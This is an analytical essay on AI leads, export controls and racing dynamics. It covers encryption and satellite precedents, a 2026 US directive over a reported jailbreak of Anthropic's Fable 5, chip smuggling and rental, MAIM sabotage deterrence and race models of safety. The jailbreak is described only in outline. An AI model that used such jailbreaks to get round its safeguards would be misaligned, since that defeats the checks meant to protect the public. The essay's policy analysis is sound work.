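Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. The official procedure did not include such a count. At least 167 of the 805 products used algorithms stronger than DES. They judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average.

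Brokat, a German firm, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue. American controls on encryption had given Brokat a way into a much larger business, and American companies lost sales of software that no export control covered.

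An industry group that wanted looser controls helped to pay for the count. It is also hard to tell from a list of products how many people used them. The National Research Council had noted that the compilers of an earlier edition had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products on their list and knew the others from brochures. But the 1999 figures are good evidence that a determined buyer had plenty of choice, which is what matters for foreign availability.

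The government announced a much looser policy in September 1999 and put it into effect on 14 January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), exporters still had to submit products for review before sale and report on their exports afterwards. The government gave up controlling ordinary customers but kept its power to review sales of strong encryption to the few it most worried about, namely foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

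George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says only that its count "arguably" led to changes in the controls. That caution is appropriate because the government was also under other pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes bills in Congress and First Amendment challenges in court. Foreign availability made the controls hard to defend, but removing them took several years of lawsuits and lobbying.

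### Satellite images and computers

The American government eventually made the terms of satellite imaging licences depend on whether similar pictures were available from foreign sources. When Congress passed the law on private imaging satellites in 1992, no such satellites existed. At first the government attached permanent limits to each licence, such as the finest detail a company could show. These limits worked reasonably well while American companies were often the only source of such pictures.

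The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's rule *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) explains why the agency abandoned this approach. Foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 remote sensing systems since 2006, and more than 40 other countries had such systems. American licences barred companies from selling radar images with detail finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign companies sold them at 0.24 metres. Matching the foreign limit would not have helped much either, because American companies can at best draw level if the regulator loosens a limit only after foreign companies have passed it.

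The agency had first proposed sorting satellites by how dangerous their pictures were. Companies objected that almost everything would count as high-risk, and the final rule sorts them mainly by who else can supply the same data.

| Tier | Who else can supply the data | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources outside the agency's control, such as foreign companies | Only the minimum that the law requires |
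| 2 | Other American licensees only | The company must obey temporary orders to limit imaging, known as "shutter control" |
| 3 | Nobody | As Tier 2, plus temporary conditions for one year, which officials can extend to three |

The rule treats the lead in satellite imaging as temporary. When a foreign company catches up with a Tier 2 satellite, the government can move the satellite to Tier 1. In Tier 3, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can ask for conditions to last beyond three years. The conditions give the government time to protect its own activities, for example by hiding them better, before images as good as the satellite's become common.

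The first Tier 3 conditions expired in July 2023. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023), NOAA removed 39 of them and kept a few at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must renew that request every year. SpaceRef reported that the American company Umbra then published a radar image with 16-centimetre detail. NOAA also had a commercial reason to remove the conditions, because it wanted American companies to lead the market. Outsiders cannot tell how well the armed forces used the three years.

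A similar rule for AI would need much shorter periods, since three years is several times the current lead. It would also work only for models that a company keeps on its own machines, since nobody can recall released weights.

The United States had also relaxed its controls on computers, as it had with satellites, but with less planning. In 1993 William Perry, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said it would be impractical to control computers that anybody could buy in a shop, a remark the National Research Council quotes with approval. In 1996, a computer sold to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a licence if it exceeded 7 billion theoretical operations a second. By 2002, the government had raised that limit to 190 billion as faster computers came onto the market. Buyers could also connect several cheap machines, so a limit on any single machine became less effective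 every year.

### The directive of June 2026

The American government first used export controls to shut foreigners out of particular AI models on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

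Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all users, including Americans. AI companies generally do not know their users' nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed a way to check nationality.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. This one amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that defenders use this capability every day. This is Anthropic's own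 account, and the company had a strong incentive to play the matter down.

Anthropic's argument resembles a claim of foreign availability, but it would fail the legal test because GPT-5.5 is American, and the government could in principle have restricted it too. Four days later, Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2, which is a better example. The model was well behind the best American ones, but restricting Fable 5 could not stop foreigners from using GLM-5.2 to look for simple flaws. If Anthropic was right about what the jailbreak could do, the directive was delaying access to something that people abroad could soon get free.

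According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the government lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Until then, the order denied foreigners the two models' full abilities, which no Chinese model could match, but it also denied them to American programmers and Anthropic's own researchers. A control that applied only to foreign customers the government had reason to suspect would have done far less harm, but it would have required someone to identify those customers.

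### Foreign subsidiaries and the comparison with spyware

Since July the government has mostly let the companies decide whom to serve. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as probably having ties to the Chinese armed forces. Supplying the subsidiaries was legal at the time because the restrictions on the parent companies did not cover their subsidiaries' use of AI services.

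Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American, but they have different access policies. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its rules, and in June it suspended users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation. Anthropic is stricter about Chinese customers. A buyer turned away by one company can therefore try another. Even when a country is months ahead of its rivals, its own companies may compete to sell them access to the technology.

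The Atlantic Council compares this to the trade in spyware, software that secretly collects information from phones or computers. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which dozens of countries coordinate their export controls, added spyware to their list. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the rules loosely. The think tank's survey of the market from 1992 to 2024 found that sellers repeatedly set up subsidiaries abroad to get around restrictions. The Israeli company QuaDream reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel.

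The comparison is imperfect because QuaDream was a seller escaping its own government, whereas in AI the buyer usually hides behind a subsidiary, and the seller may be glad to catch it. An AI company can also cut off a customer after the sale, which is harder for a company that has delivered its software. The comparison is still useful because in both trades a new company takes days to register, while a government takes months to add a name to a list. The Atlantic Council therefore wants resellers and business customers to disclose who ultimately owns them, and officials to track the individuals behind restricted companies as well as the companies themselves.

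Better checks of this kind would make American models harder to get but would not affect access to Chinese ones. The Chinese government reportedly plans to restrict access to China's best models. If it stopped Chinese developers from releasing weights, American controls on models would delay refused customers longer than they do now, because those customers would have fewer alternatives. They could still run every model released before the change. If Beijing limited only foreign access to Chinese online services and left weights free to download, foreign availability would change little.

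### Why controls on chips last longer

Anyone can copy a model's weights almost for free, but each chip has to be manufactured and can do only one job at a time. Smuggling 10,000 chips into China gives Chinese companies only those 10,000 chips. The argument about foreign availability is over quality for models but largely over quantity for chips, since Huawei already makes AI chips but apparently not enough of them.

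The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the main American designer, responded with the H800, whose slower connections to other chips kept it just within the rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. In December 2025, however, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a better chip than any it could legally have sold there before, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

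Smugglers also get around the controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is more than the 100,000 chips that xAI's Colossus, one of the world's largest AI data centres, had when it opened in 2024. Even so, the Institute for Progress estimates that American companies have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones.

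Chinese companies have been able to rent chips abroad more easily than smuggle them in. A company sends its code and data to a data centre elsewhere in Asia, trains its model there and downloads the weights. The chips never enter China, so the rules on exporting chips did not prevent this. In late 2026 the American government began to make such rentals harder.

The effect on the lead could be considerable, as Zhipu's reported delays suggest. If losing its rented computing power made Moonshot release a major model once a year instead of every six months, and each model were still four months behind at release, its average lag would rise from seven months to ten, and its maximum from ten to 16. The four-month figure may be optimistic for Moonshot, since a model that takes twice as long could be further behind when it arrives.

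The formula for computing power gives a similar answer. When a follower's computing falls by half, its lag grows by ln(2)/ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which effective computing grows each year. With the 13-fold growth implied by the Institute for Progress's estimate, the added lag is about three months. Across the range of published growth rates, it is between two and seven months. At 13-fold growth, Chinese companies would have to lose about 40% of their computing for the gap to widen from six and a half months to the forecast nine. Whether the new restrictions remove that much depends on how much computing these companies rent, how well the government enforces the rules and how quickly Huawei replaces what they lose.

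Decentralised training may weaken the restrictions further. Chips that train a model together normally have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method in which separate groups of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before comparing results, which cuts communication about 500-fold. Reinforcement learning is even easier to split up, because machines in many places can attempt tasks and send back only the outcomes. The American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way in 2025, though leading models are much larger.

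Spreading chips across many sites mainly helps developers evade controls. Small batches of smuggled chips become more useful, and 50 modest rentals under different names are harder to spot than one enormous one. But a developer with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power still has a sixteenth when its chips are in 50 buildings, and probably gets less out of them. Controls on chip factories and chip sales should therefore hold up better than controls that rely on noticing large data centres.

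### Displacement against delay

Critics of export controls argue that restrictions drive customers to suppliers who are harder to govern. The German encryption company Brokat got its start by serving such customers, and NOAA thought strict licences had pushed some American satellite businesses overseas. A hacker who switches from Claude to GLM-5.3 on his own machine also escapes Anthropic's monitoring. Harmless customers switch too, and their money helps fund the next Chinese model.

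Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes the same argument about chips. He says that if Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which can spend the income on developing better chips. Nvidia would benefit from selling more chips to China, but that does not make his argument wrong. Renting adds a further difficulty, because a company that rents out chips in an allied country can monitor a Chinese customer and cut off its access. The United States loses that influence once the customer moves to Huawei chips in China.

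The case for chip controls is that this kind of displacement is slow. Encryption software needed only a few good programmers, and Brokat built a large business on it in about four years. A chip industry needs machines that only ASML makes, so extra demand for Huawei's chips does not automatically increase their supply. China had also made chip self-sufficiency a national goal by 2015, long before the controls, and would presumably have supported Huawei anyway. If the next two or three years matter most, a control that slows China now could be worthwhile even if it strengthens Huawei by the 2030s.

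The case for using controls to delay rivals is currently stronger than the critics' case against it when the controls apply to chips. The critics have the better argument about models, at least for any capability that an open-weight model already has. Restricting a new model for a few months can still be reasonable if defenders keep their access and somebody uses the time to fix software.

The most direct evidence that could change this judgment is how many usable AI chips China makes. If Huawei's additional chips each year provide less computing power than the controls keep out, the controls are still reducing China's total. If they provide more, and Huawei could not have sold them while Nvidia's were available, the critics are right.

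Comparing Chinese developers with one another might separate the effect of the chip restrictions from that of the new defences against distillation, which cannot be done from the overall lag alone. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and other developers presumably rent less. If the firms that depend most on renting fall further behind the others on unchanged private tests, the restrictions are probably the cause, because better protection of American models should affect every firm that relies heavily on distillation.

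The June directive was a small natural experiment in whether suspending access drives foreign customers away from American models. Anthropic knows how many of its foreign business customers used Fable 5 before 12 June and how many returned after 1 July. If nearly all of them returned, a short suspension does little commercial harm, but if many had switched to Chinese models by then and stayed with them, 19 days was enough to lose those customers.

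## What a leading state or company does when it expects to lose its lead

Export controls can slow a rival, but they rarely stop it. A leader that expects to lose its lead anyway can attack or sabotage the rival, move faster, or slow down and spend the remaining time on safety. The choice depends largely on what the leader expects to happen after the rival catches up and whether it can trust the rival's promises about that period.

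### Why a promise may not prevent a war

Preventive action is force, sabotage or coercion used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It is puzzling at first, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. Two states that agree on who would probably win would both do better to divide the prize according to those odds than to fight over it. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell explained that they may fail to do so because the rising state cannot commit itself to the bargain. Once it is stronger, it can demand a better one.

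Suppose two states are dividing a territory that yields 100 a year, and each values next year's income at 95% of this year's, so the territory is worth 2,000 today. If they fight now, the leader has an 80% chance of winning the whole territory, but the war destroys a fifth of its value. Next year the rival will finish a new weapon that permanently cuts the leader's chance of winning to 50%.

Fighting now is worth 80% of 1,600 to the leader, or 1,280. If the leader waits, it can get at most the full 100 this year. From next year the rival could expect 40 a year from a war, so it will refuse less, and the leader will get at most 60 a year, which is worth 1,140 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1,240, and the leader does slightly better by fighting, even though the war wastes 400. A permanent 70–30 split would be worth 1,400 to the leader and 600 to the rival, and both would prefer it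 to war. But the leader knows that the rival would want more than 30 next year.

Powell's general condition for fighting is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here M₁ is what the rising state can secure by fighting, M₂ is what the leader can secure, B is the total value they are dividing, and δ is the weight on next year (0.95 in the example). The left side measures how much the rising state gains in strength, and the right side is what a war would waste. In the example, the left side is 440 and the right side is 400.

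If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the condition for preventive war becomes roughly Δ > d/(1−d), where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points meets the condition. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. Speed also matters, because the rising state can compensate the leader for a slow shift as it happens. A change of 30 points spread over 20 years, for example, is only 1.5 points a year.

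The model takes the shift in power as given, but in practice the rising state could offer to slow its weapons programme. The leader would then need a way to check that the programme had slowed.

### The American debates about the Soviet Union and China

Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly to stop other countries from getting atomic weapons. In January 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons in any country that was not a firm ally, before that country became a threat. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a public speech starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the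 Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week. President Truman then said in a broadcast that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

Moral objections mattered, but an attack also looked unlikely to work. The United States had 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. In Powell's terms, the cost of war was very high. Groves's twenty-year forecast also made the shift in power look distant, until the Soviet test proved him wrong and ended the American monopoly.

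China was much weaker, and American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme more seriously. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet government would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, examined options that included air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. He concluded in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks.

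On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

The expected shift in power was small because the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China would have a few. If American officials had expected their chance of prevailing to fall by five percentage points, Powell's condition would have justified war only if the expected losses from fighting were less than about 5% of the value of what was at stake. American intelligence was also poor. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium from a plant that analysts thought was not yet producing enough. An attack could easily have missed something important and delayed China by only a few years.

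Leaders do not always accept losing a monopoly, even though they did in both of these cases. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when it expected a large shift in power and thought it would lose little from a single raid. Preventive action becomes more tempting when the attacker stands to lose less than it would in a war, and an attacker may have very little to lose by sabotaging a computer system.

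### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of such a system could develop new weapons so quickly that it might be able to disarm its nuclear rivals. In their view, those rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait to see whether the state kept its promises.

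Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which each state deters the others from attempting to dominate by threatening to disable any project that gets too close. Sabotage could begin with covert tampering that spoils a training run, continue with cyberattacks on data centres and end with physical attacks on them. They recommend that states explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from ordinary commercial services.

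The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear arrangement in which each side can retaliate after an attack. But *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that MAIM relies on acting before the other side succeeds. A state therefore needs to know what its rival is doing in time to act, but it does not need to be able to survive an attack and strike back.

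AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that governments can track a rival's AI progress well enough to know when to sabotage it. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and cannot be photographed. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a harmless project, or it might overlook a new design and do nothing. If each side fears an attack, each has a reason to attack first. Spying makes this worse because an agent checking a rival's progress looks just like one stealing its methods.

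Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM, since states would spy on and fear each other anyway. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections. This answers part of the objection, but a government that knows its rival will attack at a certain point has a new reason to hide how close it is. The American government learned of the Soviet bomb from dust after the test, and under MAIM, finding out after the event would be too late.

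It is also unclear when a state should act. The proposed threshold is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive it would have to be.

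One weakness of the comparison is that everyone would notice the collapse of the American electricity grid, whereas a company can automate its research one task at a time, without crossing the line on any particular day. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the underlying requirement as a level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems, but nobody has shown that such a level exists.

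In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford summarises MAIM as starting from the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. He and Oscar Delaney question that premise because China and the United States are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive AI improvement could turn a few months into an overwhelming lead. If Hendrycks and Khoja are wrong, the expected shift in power is smaller and there is less reason for sabotage.

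Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state threatened with sabotage might as well try, since it loses the project whether it gives up or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can still slow a determined state, which would have to spend money protecting its data centres and might choose less risky research methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is weaker than claiming that the threat would stop a state from trying.

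Dispersed computing would give saboteurs more targets. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, and each spreads out its work to some degree. For now Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument, because leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. That could change if the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a quarter of its previous level each year, as one projection has it. A project that needs a conspicuous data centre today could then need a sixteenth of the computing in two years.

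Escalation is the most serious danger. Rehman and colleagues worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the best models. They want states to begin with small acts of sabotage as warnings, but this could go wrong. In Powell's model, if a government expects to lose only 2% of what is at stake by using sabotage, a shift in power of just over two percentage points is enough to justify it. Governments would then have a reason to sabotage one another often, and any of these attacks could provoke retaliation that causes losses much greater than 2%. Sabotage also rarely ends the competition, since the victim usually has copies of its model and can start again.

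### How much safety competitors give up

A leader that cannot stop its rival may try to develop the technology faster. In AI, it can gain some of that speed by shortening testing and weakening safeguards. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety competitors would give up for speed.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everybody. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it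 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The easiest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. The cost is an extra chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

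es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the safety they choose.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, safety depends on the lead. Let Δ be the difference in capability between the best team and the second. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore won't try to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, and the most caution the leader can afford is

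s = Δ/e.

With enmity at its maximum, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.2, the risk rises to 80%.

The next table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 1. At this value, the largest possible difference in skill is worth as much as giving up all safety.

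| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages depend on an invented scale and are not forecasts, but the pattern is informative. More enmity between teams always increases the danger. Adding teams usually does too, but it can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a skilled team that has no need to take risks. The danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is just behind.

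The finding about knowledge is the least secure, because it depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck for a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 10.

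When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut back on safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless small leads are highly decisive, so publishing capabilities usually makes the race safer than keeping them private. Their example is the wartime atomic bomb, which the United States pursued urgently because it did not know how little progress Germany had made. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

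It isn't obvious which version fits AI better. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be more decisive when a technology builds on an existing one, as each new AI model does. But a company that loses the race to release one model can win with the next.

A large lead is not always safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a wide gap to be more risky when enmity was high and less risky when it was low. In that model, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, which gives some behavioural support for worrying about laggards. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. The game involved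 no real disaster, so the result is better evidence of how people react to competition than of how a company's board would behave.

### Whether a lead can pay for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for AI development to slow so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Leaders of several other American companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

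Amodei also wrote, in a passage that Qian quotes, that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He argued that if American companies slowed by more than this lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. He therefore wanted the largest possible lead, "to give us the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively".

A leader that slows down while its rivals continue loses its lead over time. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and never slow down, an American pause would end the lead in seven months, and development at half speed would end it in 14.

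ChinaTalk argues that the Americans could slow down for longer than if Chinese progress were independent of theirs, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for the models, methods and cheap data they get by following the Americans. As a rough illustration, suppose half of a follower's speed comes from its own work and half depends on the leader's speed. If the leader works at half speed, the follower works at three-quarters speed, and a seven-month lead lasts 28 months. If the leader stops altogether, the lead lasts 14 months.

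The method of slowing also matters. The conversion the Institute for Progress uses implies that American companies would lose only about three months if they permanently gave up half their computing power but kept growing it at the same rate. Growing it more slowly would be worse because the loss would keep increasing. ChinaTalk also considers a rule under which companies continue building models but release them six months later. Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap in what each side can build might not shrink and could grow. The delay wouldn't slow progress inside American companies, but it would give them longer to test each model.

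ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement with China. The estimate behind this conclusion is uncertain because distillation may account for much less than half of the lead. A follower that uses the slowdown to do its own research may also need less help afterward. The argument is good evidence that the United States would not immediately lose its lead during a short slowdown, but much weaker evidence about a slowdown of several years.

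Qian doubts that any measured lead would satisfy American policymakers. Their policies imply that a larger lead is always better, and each new Chinese advantage becomes a reason for delay. Qian thinks many of these advantages are exaggerated. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and the big Chinese platforms have little incentive to share their data, which casts doubt on China's supposed data advantage.

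Qian is probably right that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. Amodei's position has the same weakness unless he says how many months would be enough. But American policymakers have some reason for caution, because their measurements of the gap are imprecise and a mistake would be hard to reverse. They could address both problems by deciding in advance how much of the lead to give up and which measurement would make them stop.

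### When companies can pace each other

A slowdown also has to survive competition among American companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies could. While the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens.

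Two rival companies may both race forever. In the other possible outcome, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader advances a chosen distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The rival keeps racing, which doesn't add to the risk at first because the risk depends on how far the leader has advanced. Once the two are level, a pause works only if both take part.

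Two level companies at the edge of safety do at least as well by pacing together as by racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ summarises the risk of disaster from racing, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed. The number α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If joint progress at top speed raises profits by 20% a year and safety advances half as fast, λ must be at least 10% a year before the companies slow down. That threshold is alarmingly high, partly because the companies in the model care only about their own profits. A company that also cared about the public would slow down at a lower level of risk.

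Pacing together may fail even when it would benefit both companies. At intermediate levels of risk, racing is also stable, since neither company gains by slowing alone. Racing stops being stable only at higher levels of risk. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a company that can hide a new model until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about models that companies have built but not released. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge usually increases the danger, but the teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another afterwards.

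### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Two companies have safety rules that depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

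OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. It also said it would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

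Anthropic's rule depends on how close the competitor is, so it applies even when the competitor is careful. It removes the promise to pause in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety. Companies can also dispute how close a competitor is, since different tests put the same Chinese model anywhere from two to seven months behind. Two American companies could each decide not to pause because the other was too close.

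OpenAI's provision is narrower because it applies only after another developer releases something dangerous. That could still happen often. If OpenAI judged an open-weight model to be high-risk, the condition would probably be met at once, since users can remove its safeguards.

Both companies have a reasonable argument that a pause by the more careful developer could leave a less careful one in front. Strict safeguards on a model also achieve little if anyone can download an equivalent. This justifies relaxing some restrictions on customers, but not weakening protection against theft or losing control of a model during testing. A competitor's carelessness does not make a company's own accident less harmful. If two companies each have an independent 5% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is nearly 10%.

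## How rules are made once several actors hold the technology

A company can loosen its own safety rules when a competitor catches up, but an international rule needs the competitor's consent. A rival that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept terms that would keep it behind. Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of how governments have handled this problem. In 1946 the United States, which still had a monopoly, offered to hand the technology to an international body, but no agreement was reached. By 1968 five countries had the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union jointly wrote a treaty to stop others from getting it.

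### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan for international control of atomic energy. The committee reasoned that an enrichment plant can serve either a power station or a bomb, so inspectors visiting national plants would have to guess what the operators intended. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Inspectors would then have a much easier job, because any enrichment plant outside the authority would be illegal whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would gain little and the seizure would warn everyone else.

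Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version of the American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added a rule that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, and only then discuss control. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

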